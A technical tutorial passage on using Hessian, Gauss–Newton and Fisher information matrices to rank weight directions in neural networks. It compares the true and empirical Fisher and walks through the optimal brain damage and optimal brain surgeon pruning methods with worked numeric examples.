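# Hessian and Fisher information methods for finding the weight directions that matter in a neural network

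## What the curvature of the loss says about a weight direction

Hessian and Fisher information methods are mathematical tools for finding which changes to a trained neural network's weights would alter what the network does. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, layer after layer, to produce an output. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and the training procedure doesn't record what any of them is for.

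The bluntest way to test whether a weight matters is ablation, which means removing the weight, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing what changes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that removing a single weight could destroy a language model's ability to generate text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Setting one of them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly what guessing would give.

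Finding such a weight is the hard part. Size looks like an obvious clue, and it turns out to be a poor one. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models, they could measure no effect at all. The largest weights in one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than any in OLMo-1B, a model that two zeroed weights are enough to ruin. (The five models may still have critical weights somewhere. Yu and colleagues had found theirs by tracing unusually large signals inside the network, whereas the search in the five models went by size alone.)

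Ablating each weight separately in a network with seven billion weights is impractical, and it would miss any effect that appears only when several weights change together. A weight direction is a combination of weights that change together in fixed proportions, and a network has infinitely many of them, so researchers can't test them all. Instead, they try to predict the effect of a change without making it, usually starting from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

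### The loss close to the trained weights

Write all the weights as one long vector θ, and a change to them as δ. The Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a smooth function near a point, gives the loss after the change as

L(θ + δ) = L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The first term is the loss at the current weights. In the second, g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight, so gᵀδ is the change in loss predicted from the slopes alone. The third term contains the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The "smaller terms" involve third and higher derivatives. Dropping them leaves the quadratic approximation, which is good for small steps but not guaranteed to be good for large ones.

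At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the Hessian term is the first one that can contribute to a change in the loss. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, the classic paper on deleting weights with second derivatives, Le Cun, Denker and Solla trained the network first and then assumed the gradient was zero.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that training typically stops where the gradient is small but not zero, and that some directions still lead downhill. The gradient term grows with the length of the step and the Hessian term with its square, so for a short enough step even a small slope changes the loss more than the curvature does.

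One way around the problem is to change the loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a behavioural loss, which ignores the right answers and measures how far the changed network's outputs depart from those of the original:

L_B(θ) = average over the data of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* stands for the original weights and f for the function the network computes. The behavioural loss is zero at θ* and never negative, so θ* is a minimum and the gradient there is exactly zero, even if training was unfinished.

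When the gradient is close to zero, a small step of length t along a unit vector v raises the loss by about ½ t² vᵀHv. The quantity vᵀHv is the curvature along v, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in that direction.

### Two weights and four directions

A very small network shows why directions are worth the trouble. It has two inputs, two weights and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the average squared error. For a linear network like this one the Hessian is the correlation matrix of the inputs, the average of their products with one another, as Willamette University's *Optimal Weight and Learning Rates for Linear Networks* sets out. Suppose the data consist of just two inputs, (3, 3) and (1, −1). The average square of each coordinate is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the average of their product is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so

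```
H = | 5  4 |
    | 4  5 |
```

We take a step of length one from the minimum in each of four directions. The loss is exactly quadratic here, so the figures are exact except for rounding.

| Step of length one along | Output change on (3, 3) | Output change on (1, −1) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| first weight only | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| second weight only | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1)/√2, both weights up | 4.24 | 0 | 4.5 |
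| (1, −1)/√2, one up and one down | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

Judged one at a time, the two weights look identical. Judged by direction, one combination is nine times as costly as the other.

The last two rows are the eigenvectors of H, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is 9 times the original, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. The stretching factors, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues, and each is the curvature along its eigenvector. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector raises the loss by half its eigenvalue. Because a Hessian is symmetric, it always has a complete set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Each single-weight direction here lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, so its curvature is the plain average of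 9 and 1, which is 5. Scoring the weights one at a time therefore doesn't reveal that one direction is steep and the other shallow.

If we remove the input (1, −1) from the data, x₁ always equals x₂. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then changes no output, however large the step. The eigenvalue for that direction drops to zero, and the direction is degenerate, meaning that the network's behaviour changes little or not at all along it over the stated data and range. Degeneracy depends on the data, so this direction is no longer degenerate if we put (1, −1) back.

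Large networks have degenerate directions for the same reason. Bushnaq and colleagues show that if the activations in a layer (the numbers that its neurons output) satisfy a fixed linear relation across the dataset, the weights can move in as many directions as the next layer has neurons without changing the network's output on that dataset. Other degenerate directions come from the architecture. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention head has a pair of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs give the same output. Exact linear relations hardly ever occur in practice, which is why the definition uses the words "hardly changes".

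A free direction has a zero eigenvalue, but the converse does not hold. For example, a loss that grows as w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but still increases as w moves away from 0.

### Most directions are cheap and a few are ruinous

The average curvature over random directions equals the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If a network has billions of weights and only a few large eigenvalues, with the rest close to zero, a step along one of the steep directions raises the loss far more than a random step of the same length, which has only a small component in those directions.

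Chen and colleagues found results that fit this picture in chat models of seven to eight billion weights. They moved the weights along a random direction and re-ran benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 until the typical weight had moved by more than 0.0015. Coding was more fragile. Its score started at 0.88, was down to 0.45 at 0.005 and reached zero at 0.006. When they used an optimiser to search for the worst direction and took steps of the same lengths along it, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

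The flat stretch is partly due to the choice of measure. A benchmark answer is scored as right or wrong, so it can stay right while the model's confidence in it falls. When the same group scored the model by the likelihood it gave to text, performance changed smoothly. They also measured finite steps and took no second derivatives, so the result is evidence about the general shape of the landscape but doesn't show how well a Hessian would have predicted it.

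### What "important" can mean

People say that a weight direction "matters" in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the narrowest sense, a weight direction matters if a small change along it raises the loss. Curvature measures this directly if the gradient is zero or close to it.

In a second sense, a direction matters if removing it changes what the network does. Removing a direction sets the weights' component along it to zero, so the effect depends on the size of that component as well as on the curvature. Suppose the two-weight network has settled on w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2. These weights have no component along the steep direction (1, 1), so removing that direction leaves the loss unchanged. Removing the component along the shallow direction raises the loss by 4. Deleting either weight alone raises it by 10, more than deleting both, because the two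 weights' contributions cancel on the input (3, 3).

Methods that rank weights for deletion combine curvature with the size of each weight, and they need the quadratic approximation of the loss to hold until the weight reaches zero. The approximation may not hold that far. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, Le Cun and colleagues found that the predicted and actual loss agreed well until they had deleted about 30% of the weights, then diverged.

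How much a weight appears to matter depends on how we measure the network's behavior. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the ARC-Easy quiz fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The quiz alone would have made the damage look moderate.

In the strongest sense, a direction matters if it takes part in an identifiable computation, such as closing brackets or choosing a pronoun. Curvature does not establish this. In the toy network, the shallow direction has one ninth the curvature of the steep one, yet the network's response to the input (1, −1) depends entirely on it. Low curvature may mean that a direction has no effect, that its effect is small, or that few inputs in the data use it.

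### Why look at weights at all

Most research on the insides of networks studies activations, which are easy to record and often easy to label. But activations are the results of a computation that the weights carry out, together with the simple nonlinear functions between layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that methods which imitate a network's activations with simpler functions have taught researchers a lot about its intermediate results, but leave it unclear which weights to edit for a given change in behaviour, or how the network will act on data unlike those studied. The paper promotes an alternative to these methods, which is a reason to discount its criticism somewhat. Still, the point about editing is hard to dispute, because changing a network permanently requires changing its weights.

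It may also be possible to separate a network's weights into parts, because the network does not seem to use all of them on every input. For example, when a neuron's output is zero, its outgoing weights have no effect on the network's output for that input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a method for toy models. The method splits the weights into simple components that add up to the original network, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The 2026 work applies a method derived from it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its test is a fair example of evidence for the third sense. It checks that, on each input, the components marked as unneeded can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without disrupting the output.

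The test must cover arbitrary combinations of components because components that reveal nothing about the network could pass a weaker one. For example, one could create a separate component for every training example, tune it to reproduce the network's output on that example, and label all the others unneeded there. Every output would be correct, even though one could build these components without looking inside the network.

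Bushnaq and colleagues then rewrote a single component by hand and changed the model's emoticon predictions, which is very direct evidence. But their decomposition does not fully pass their own test. When an optimiser searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded components, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

Curvature methods don't need a second model to learn the components, and they produce candidate directions that researchers can test with ablations and other experiments.

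Researchers first choose a loss, a dataset and a matrix. The full Hessian of that 67-million-weight model would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so practical methods use Hessian products, approximations of the Hessian, or a related matrix such as the Fisher information matrix. The University of Toronto's *Taylor Approximations* (2021) relates the Fisher matrix to how much a network's outputs change when its weights change. Researchers then score single weights, compute eigenvectors, and build a coordinate system for each layer. With these coordinates, they can remove low-curvature directions, look for directions that only some inputs use, compare the weights that different tasks rely on, and merge or erase weights based on the scores. To judge how much curvature reveals about a network's computation, they must also compare the predictions with real ablations and find the directions for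 which second derivatives give wrong predictions.

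## Choosing the loss, the data and the curvature matrix

The same weight direction can be flat or steep depending on the loss, the inputs, the source of the labels and the matrix used to measure curvature, which may be the Hessian or a substitute for it. Calling a direction "flat" therefore means little without stating these choices.

### Training loss or behavioural loss

The training loss is useful for testing whether a change to the weights would make the network worse at its task, but it is less suited to testing whether the change would alter what the network computes. If a change corrects one mistake and introduces another of the same size, the training loss stays the same even though the network now computes a different function. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason for using their behavioural loss, which measures the distance from the original network's outputs.

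Their other reason is that its gradient is zero at the original weights even if training was unfinished. The chain rule shows that this holds for each input separately. Write J(x) for the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. Then

∇L_B(θ) = average of 2 J(x)ᵀ (f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x))

At the original weights θ* the difference in brackets is zero for every input, so each input's gradient is zero. (At a minimum of the training loss, by contrast, the gradients of individual examples can be large and merely cancel.) Differentiating once more gives the Hessian at θ*:

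H_B = average of 2 J(x)ᵀJ(x)

The curvature along a unit vector v is therefore twice the average of ‖J(x)v‖², the squared rate at which the outputs change along v. It is zero only if a small step along v leaves every output in the dataset unchanged to first order.

Bushnaq and colleagues use the behavioural loss to define an effective parameter count, meaning the number of weights a network would need if it had no redundant ones. They take all the weight settings whose behavioural loss is below a threshold ε, call the volume of that region V(ε), and define

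N_eff(ε) = 2 × d log V(ε) / d log ε

A direction adds 1 to the count if the loss grows quadratically along it, one half if the loss grows as w⁴, and nothing if the loss doesn't change.

The threshold is used because a partly trained network contains noise as well as an algorithm. For example, one transformer trained on modular addition does better after researchers remove some of its parts. But the count depends on the threshold. If the loss along a direction is c²w² + w⁴ with c small, the direction counts as 1 at a very low threshold and as one half at a higher one. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as an open problem. They suggest a threshold about as large as the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts, when several such networks are available.

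### Gauss–Newton and the remainder

The Hessian of an ordinary training loss has an extra term. For a network with one output f and the loss ½(f − y)², the chain rule gives

H = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ + average of r ∇²f, where r = f − y

The first average is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the only term that would remain if the output were linear in the weights. The second average contains the curvature of the output multiplied by the residual r, the difference between the network's output and the label.

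A network with one weight, w, shows how much the remainder can matter. If the output is w² and the label is 1, the loss is ½(w² − 1)².

| Weight | Gauss–Newton | Remainder | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| w = 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| w = 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

At w = 1 the network fits the label exactly and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian. At w = 0 a step either way lowers the loss, but the Gauss–Newton matrix is zero, which suggests a flat direction.

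Other losses split in the same way, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replacing the residual. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove that the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix shrinks with the residuals and is zero when the network fits its data perfectly. They also note that the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as are squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models). Using it with a training loss therefore discards all negative curvature, along with any positive curvature in the remainder. For a behavioural loss, it equals the Hessian at the original weights because every residual is zero there.

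The Gauss–Newton matrix depends on where we draw the line between "network" and "loss". Kunstner and colleagues give the extreme case, in which we count the whole network as part of the loss and the matrix equals the Hessian. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) favours drawing the line at the model's output when the loss is nonlinear, so that the approximation linearises only the model. For classifiers, we usually draw it at the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

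Researchers often discard negative curvature on purpose. Influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if it had trained without a particular example, need the inverse of the Hessian H. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that stopping training early often leaves H with zero or negative eigenvalues, so the derivation no longer holds. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and λ is a positive number called damping. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) approximates this matrix for language models with up to 32 billion weights.

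*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such fixes shifted the estimate away from the effect of leaving out an example and retraining. Damping also adds λ to every eigenvalue, which makes a free direction almost indistinguishable from one whose curvature is well below λ.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification experiment. This is good evidence that the choice of matrix matters in practice, but it doesn't apply directly to ranking weight directions. Influence scores use the inverse of the matrix, which gives the shallowest directions the most weight, whereas a search for directions that matter usually starts with the steepest.

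### The Fisher matrix as the curvature of a KL divergence

For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that the network gives to label y for some input. After a change δ to the weights, the divergence is

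KL = Σ_y p_θ(y) [log p_θ(y) − log p_θ+δ(y)]

It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Expanding log p_θ+δ(y) to second order in δ cancels the first logarithm and leaves

KL ≈ −δᵀ E[∇log p] − ½ δᵀ E[∇²log p] δ

where E is the average over labels drawn from the network's own distribution. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, the average in the linear term is Σ_y ∇p(y). That is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the linear term is zero. For the quadratic term we use the identity

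−∇²log p = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − ∇²p/p

The last piece averages to zero for the same reason. Averaging over the inputs as well, we are left with

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ

The Fisher information matrix F is the Hessian of a behavioural loss, and ½ δᵀFδ predicts how far a small change δ to the weights will move the network's probabilities. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the same expansion, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the length of δ, and estimates the average from unlabelled inputs.

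For most classifiers and language models the Fisher matrix is also the Gauss–Newton matrix of the training loss. These networks turn their logits f into probabilities π with the softmax function, π_c = e^(f_c) / Σ_i e^(f_i), and the cross-entropy loss for label y is

−log π_y = −f_y + log Σ_i e^(f_i)

The label appears only in the term −f_y, which is linear, so the second derivatives with respect to the logits are the same for every label. They form the matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ, and the Gauss–Newton matrix is

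G = average of Jᵀ (diag(π) − ππᵀ) J

with J now the Jacobian of the logits. Drawing labels from the network and averaging gives exactly this matrix, so F = G at any weights, trained or not. Kunstner and colleagues prove the equality for a wider family of losses that includes squared error. It doesn't make either matrix equal to the Hessian of the training loss, which still has its remainder.

The two behavioural losses can rank directions differently. Suppose a direction shifts a single yes-or-no logit by the same amount on two inputs. A squared difference in logits counts both inputs equally. The KL divergence weights each squared shift by p(1 − p), where p is the network's probability of "yes". This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A direction that only changes logits on inputs where p is close to 0 or 1 will therefore have little curvature in the Fisher matrix.

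### Labels from the model or from the dataset

The Fisher matrix draws its labels from the network's own predictions. Much published code uses the labels in the dataset instead, and the result is the empirical Fisher. (Kunstner and colleagues warn that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for a matrix that draws its labels from the model and only its inputs from a dataset.)

Take a network with one logit that gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.9. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p = 0.1 if the label is "yes" and −p = −0.9 if it is "no". The Fisher value averages the squares with the network's own probabilities:

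0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

The empirical Fisher uses only the label in the dataset. It gives 0.01 if the label agrees with the prediction and 0.81 if it doesn't, so it differs from the true Fisher value of 0.09 by a factor of nine in either case.

Over many such inputs, the errors cancel if exactly 90% of the labels are "yes", but not if the network is right every time. The relative shortfall also grows with confidence. At p = 0.99, the Fisher value is 0.0099 and the empirical value for a correct label is 0.0001. On a training set that the network has nearly memorised, the empirical Fisher can therefore be close to zero in directions that would change the predictions, with a few mislabelled examples contributing most of what remains.

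Kunstner and colleagues say that for the true and empirical Fisher matrices to agree at a minimum, the model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels and must have seen enough data for its size to learn that distribution. They think both conditions are unlikely to hold in deep learning. In one of their deliberately small counterexamples, they fitted a straight line to 1,000 points using natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix to account for curvature. The method adapted well with the true Fisher, but with the empirical Fisher its updates were worse than those of plain gradient descent.

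In another, they fitted logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, to two groups of points. When the groups had the same spread, as the model implicitly assumes, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation at the minimum. When the spreads differed, it was badly wrong even at the minimum. The failure could not be detected from the classifier's accuracy, which was at least 85% in the cases where the approximation failed and 73% in the case where it worked. On a dataset of Boston house prices, steps computed with the two matrices sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions, although the empirical Fisher did well on another dataset, a1a.

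These examples show that the empirical Fisher does not always approximate curvature near a minimum. But they concern optimisation steps in small models, and do not show how well the empirical Fisher ranks the weights of a large model.

Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one label per input from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. The label has to be sampled at random, because always taking the most likely one would give 0.01 in the example above and zero everywhere with squared error.

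### In defence of cheap substitutes

*Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, justifies the empirical Fisher by arguing that the correct label matters most for the loss. That is a reason to care about the correct label's gradient, but squaring that gradient still doesn't produce a second derivative. In the one-logit example, the cross-entropy loss has a curvature of 0.09 whichever label is correct.

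A better defence of the empirical Fisher treats it as a measure of slope rather than curvature. Along a unit vector v, it equals the average squared slope of the individual examples' losses. *Less is MoE* (2026), which uses it to decide which specialised subnetworks to remove from a language model, relates the score to the first-order change in loss in this way. A high score then means that a small step along v would noticeably raise or lower the loss on at least some examples, which is useful to know about a weight.

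Researchers also use versions that take even less compute. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and must not forget the earlier ones, van de Ven (2025) found in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the most common calculation is cruder than the empirical Fisher.

The cheapest version of all comes from the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The popular optimiser Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, typically updated as

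v_new = 0.999 v_old + 0.001 g²

where g is the average gradient over the current batch of examples. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether v could stand in for the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, the part that scores each weight separately. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) lists what it gets wrong: it ignores interactions between weights, takes its labels from the dataset and lags behind the current weights. The lag can be long. With the factor 0.999, gradients more than 1,000 steps old still make up about 37% of the average in a long run. Li and colleagues add that Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, whereas the usual calculation squares them first.

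They compared the two in six settings, four of which appear here. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Use of the scores | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight versions of a language model | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Deleting 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random deletion) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
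| Learning ten image tasks in turn | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 (no protection) |

Adam's average did about as well as the empirical Fisher. Loading it for the eight merged models took under a tenth of a second, while computing fresh Fisher values took about eight hours. Adam's average scored higher when Li and colleagues merged each model's last checkpoint, but the empirical Fisher scored higher, 59.0 to 55.1, when they merged each model's best checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). In a different merging method, plain averaging came within about 0.1 points of both.

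The size of the scores was less reliable than their order. Size matters in the continual-learning method because it uses the scores as penalties. Adam's average scored only 61.5 without rescaling, no better than having no protection. The average is also often unavailable, because developers seldom publish the optimiser's state with a finished model.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar result for pruning, the deletion of low-scoring weights. On OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, computing the empirical Fisher afresh was not consistently better than reusing Adam's average, whether pruning removed 70% or 90% of the weights.

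Both comparisons measure against the empirical Fisher, so they show that one easily computed score can replace another, but they don't test what is lost by taking labels from the dataset instead of sampling them from the model. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) tries to address this with a proof, which assumes that the weights are near an optimum and that the model's distribution of labels equals the data's. Kunstner and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. For a rough ranking of single weights, Adam's average looks good enough. For eigenvectors, or for predicting the size of a change, the sampled Fisher is safer and takes no more compute than the empirical one.

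### How the inputs change what looks flat

When the Fisher matrix is computed from a small sample, the number of flat directions mostly reflects the sample size. With C classes, each input adds a term of rank at most C − 1 to the matrix, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a network with a million weights and ten classes, 100 images can therefore show curvature in at most 900 independent directions. The other 999,100 or more look flat, even if moving along them would change the network's outputs on other images. Drawing only one label per image lowers the limit to 100.

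Scores for single weights need less data. In the OPT-125M experiment, perplexity was nearly the same whether the fresh estimate used 128, 512 or 2,048 samples. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of classifying emotions from recordings of brain activity, needed about 500 samples before the empirical Fisher came close to the true one. These numbers depend on the model and the data, and a larger sample doesn't help if the model's probabilities are wrong. The same study notes that even the true Fisher can then approximate the Hessian poorly.

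The content of the sample also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues worry that weights which are free on the training data may affect the outputs on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduces this danger by pushing unused weights towards zero, where they have little effect on new kinds of input. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to the weights the network already has. Moving the weights a long way along a "free" direction could still change the outputs on kinds of input that were missing from the sample.

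The sample should therefore contain the behaviour in question. To find the directions a language model needs for French, researchers have to include enough French text that averaging over everything else doesn't hide the effect. Any suitable text will do, because the Fisher matrix and the behavioural loss can be computed without correct answers.

| Choice | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of the training loss | Second derivatives and labelled data; eigenvalues may be negative | Predicting changes in training loss, including downhill curvature |
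| Gauss–Newton matrix of the training loss | Derivatives of every output; loses the remainder | Training loss when residuals are small, or when the method needs an inverse |
| Hessian of a squared-difference behavioural loss | Derivatives of every output; no labels | Finding directions that leave the outputs unchanged |
| Fisher matrix, computed exactly | Derivatives of every logit; no labels | Predicting changes in the output probabilities |
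| Fisher matrix, one sampled label per input | One gradient per input; noisy | The same purpose in large models, with plenty of inputs |
| Empirical Fisher | One gradient per input; labelled data | Ranking weights by how strongly individual losses respond |
| Adam's running average | Almost nothing if the optimiser's state survives | Rough rankings of single weights |

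## Ranking single weights for removal

An early use of curvature matrices was pruning trained networks to make them smaller or faster. Pruning well requires an estimate of each weight's saliency, the rise in the loss when that weight is deleted. Two methods from around 1990, optimal brain damage (OBD) and optimal brain surgeon (OBS), estimate saliency from second derivatives. The main second-order methods for pruning language models are adapted from these two.

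### Optimal brain damage

Le Cun and colleagues simplified the Taylor expansion of the loss with three assumptions. Converged training and a quadratic loss leave only the Hessian term:

½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σ_i h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_i≠j h_ij δ_i δ_j

The remaining assumption is that the Hessian is diagonal, so that weights don't interact and the second sum is zero. Deleting weight i changes it by −w_i, so its saliency is

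s_i = ½ h_ii w_i²

A large weight can have low saliency if the loss is flat along it. Pruning by size alone amounts to assuming that every h_ii is the same.

Le Cun and colleagues assumed a diagonal Hessian to save computation. Their network had about 2,600 weights, so the full matrix had 6.5 million entries, whereas the diagonal takes about as much work as a gradient. For a single input, the entry for the weight from neuron j to neuron i is

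h = (∂²L/∂a_i²) x_j²

where x_j is the output of neuron j and a_i is the total input to neuron i. The first factor comes from a backward pass through the layers, like the one that computes gradients. The second shows that a weight has no curvature on inputs for which its source neuron is silent.

The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrain and repeat. On Le Cun and colleagues' digit-recognition network, deleting by saliency raised the loss far less than deleting by size, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. After about 800 deletions, the sum of the saliencies no longer predicted the actual loss well. They attribute this to the neglected interactions between weights, which add up as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which grow when the deleted weights are large. With retraining,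 they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on the training or test examples.

They also used saliencies to redesign an older network with 10,000 weights. A chart of the saliencies showed large groups of expendable weights, and they removed the whole second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only by 50% on new examples, and the network classified more of the new digits correctly.

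### Optimal brain surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the assumptions of converged training and a quadratic loss but used the full Hessian. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries were as large as the diagonal ones. They also adjusted the remaining weights to make up for the deleted one.

To delete weight q, we look for the change δ that raises the loss least while bringing w_q to zero:

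minimise ½ δᵀHδ subject to e_qᵀδ + w_q = 0

Here e_q is the vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with an unknown multiplier λ:

½ δᵀHδ + λ(e_qᵀδ + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ + λe_q = 0, or δ = −λH⁻¹e_q. Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The best change and its cost are then

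δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

s_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/h_qq, the other weights don't move, and the OBS formula is the same as OBD's. Otherwise, the OBS saliency is lower than or equal to the OBD saliency, because OBS minimises over all possible adjustments to the other weights, including no adjustment.

The method needs the inverse of H. Hassibi and Stork used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a network with one output is the average of xₘxₘᵀ over P training examples, where xₘ is the gradient of the output on example m. Adding one such term to a matrix changes its inverse in a simple way, so they could build the inverse one example at a time:

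H⁻¹ₘ₊₁ = H⁻¹ₘ − (H⁻¹ₘ x xᵀ H⁻¹ₘ) / (P + xᵀ H⁻¹ₘ x), with x = xₘ₊₁

The inverse Hessian starts at I/α, with α between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. Each example lowers the inverse along the weight directions that affect the network's output on that example. A weight that affects no example's output keeps its diagonal entry of 1/α, so its saliency is αw²/2, which is almost zero. One pass through the data is enough, but computation and memory grow with the square of the number of weights.

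### Three weights, two rankings

Take a network with weights w = (1, 1, 1), trained to a minimum, with

```
H = | 2    1.9  0   |
    | 1.9  2    0   |
    | 0    0    0.5 |
```

The first two weights interact strongly and the third is independent of both.

| Weight | OBD saliency | OBS saliency |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0.0975 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.0975 |
| w₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

OBD deletes w₃, which has a saliency of 0.25. For OBS, we invert the upper-left block, whose determinant is 4 − 3.61 = 0.39. This gives [H⁻¹]₁₁ = 2/0.39 ≈ 5.13, so w₁ has a saliency of 1/(2 × 5.13) ≈ 0.0975. OBS deletes w₁ (or w₂, which ties with it) and increases w₂ from 1 to 1.95, which offsets nearly all of the effect of removing w₁.

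OBD estimates how much the loss would rise if we deleted w₁ and changed nothing else, which is an ordinary ablation. Here the loss would rise by 1. OBS estimates the rise after the other weights have been adjusted to compensate. A weight with a low OBS saliency is therefore replaceable, but it may still have a large effect in the original network.

Adding up the saliencies from either OBD or OBS can misstate the effect of deleting several weights. Deleting w₁ and w₂ together without correction increases the loss by ½(2 + 2 + 2 × 1.9) = 3.9, while the OBD saliencies add up to 2. The OBS saliencies add up to only 0.195, because each is calculated with the other weight still there to compensate. Hassibi and Stork avoid the problem by deleting one weight at a time and recomputing the saliencies. Once w₁ is gone and w₂ is 1.95, the saliency of w₂ rises to 3.80, so w₂ would not be deleted next.

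### XOR, the MONK's problems and NETtalk

Hassibi and Stork compared the pruning rules on a network with nine weights that computes XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one trained network with zero error, pruning by size, OBD and OBS each removed a different weight. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after deletion by size or by OBD, but the network corrected by OBS was perfect without retraining. They repeated the test from other random starts, and only OBS removed a suitable weight every time.

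The MONK's problems are three artificial classification tasks from a machine-learning competition. The baselines here were the competition's best networks, which were trained with weight decay.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after OBS | Test accuracy, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

For NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, Hassibi and Stork started with 5,546 weights, pruned to 2,438, retrained, and pruned again to 1,560. The test error fell about 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. They point out that the original NETtalk used 18,000 weights, but most of the reduction from 18,000 to 1,560 came from starting with a smaller network.

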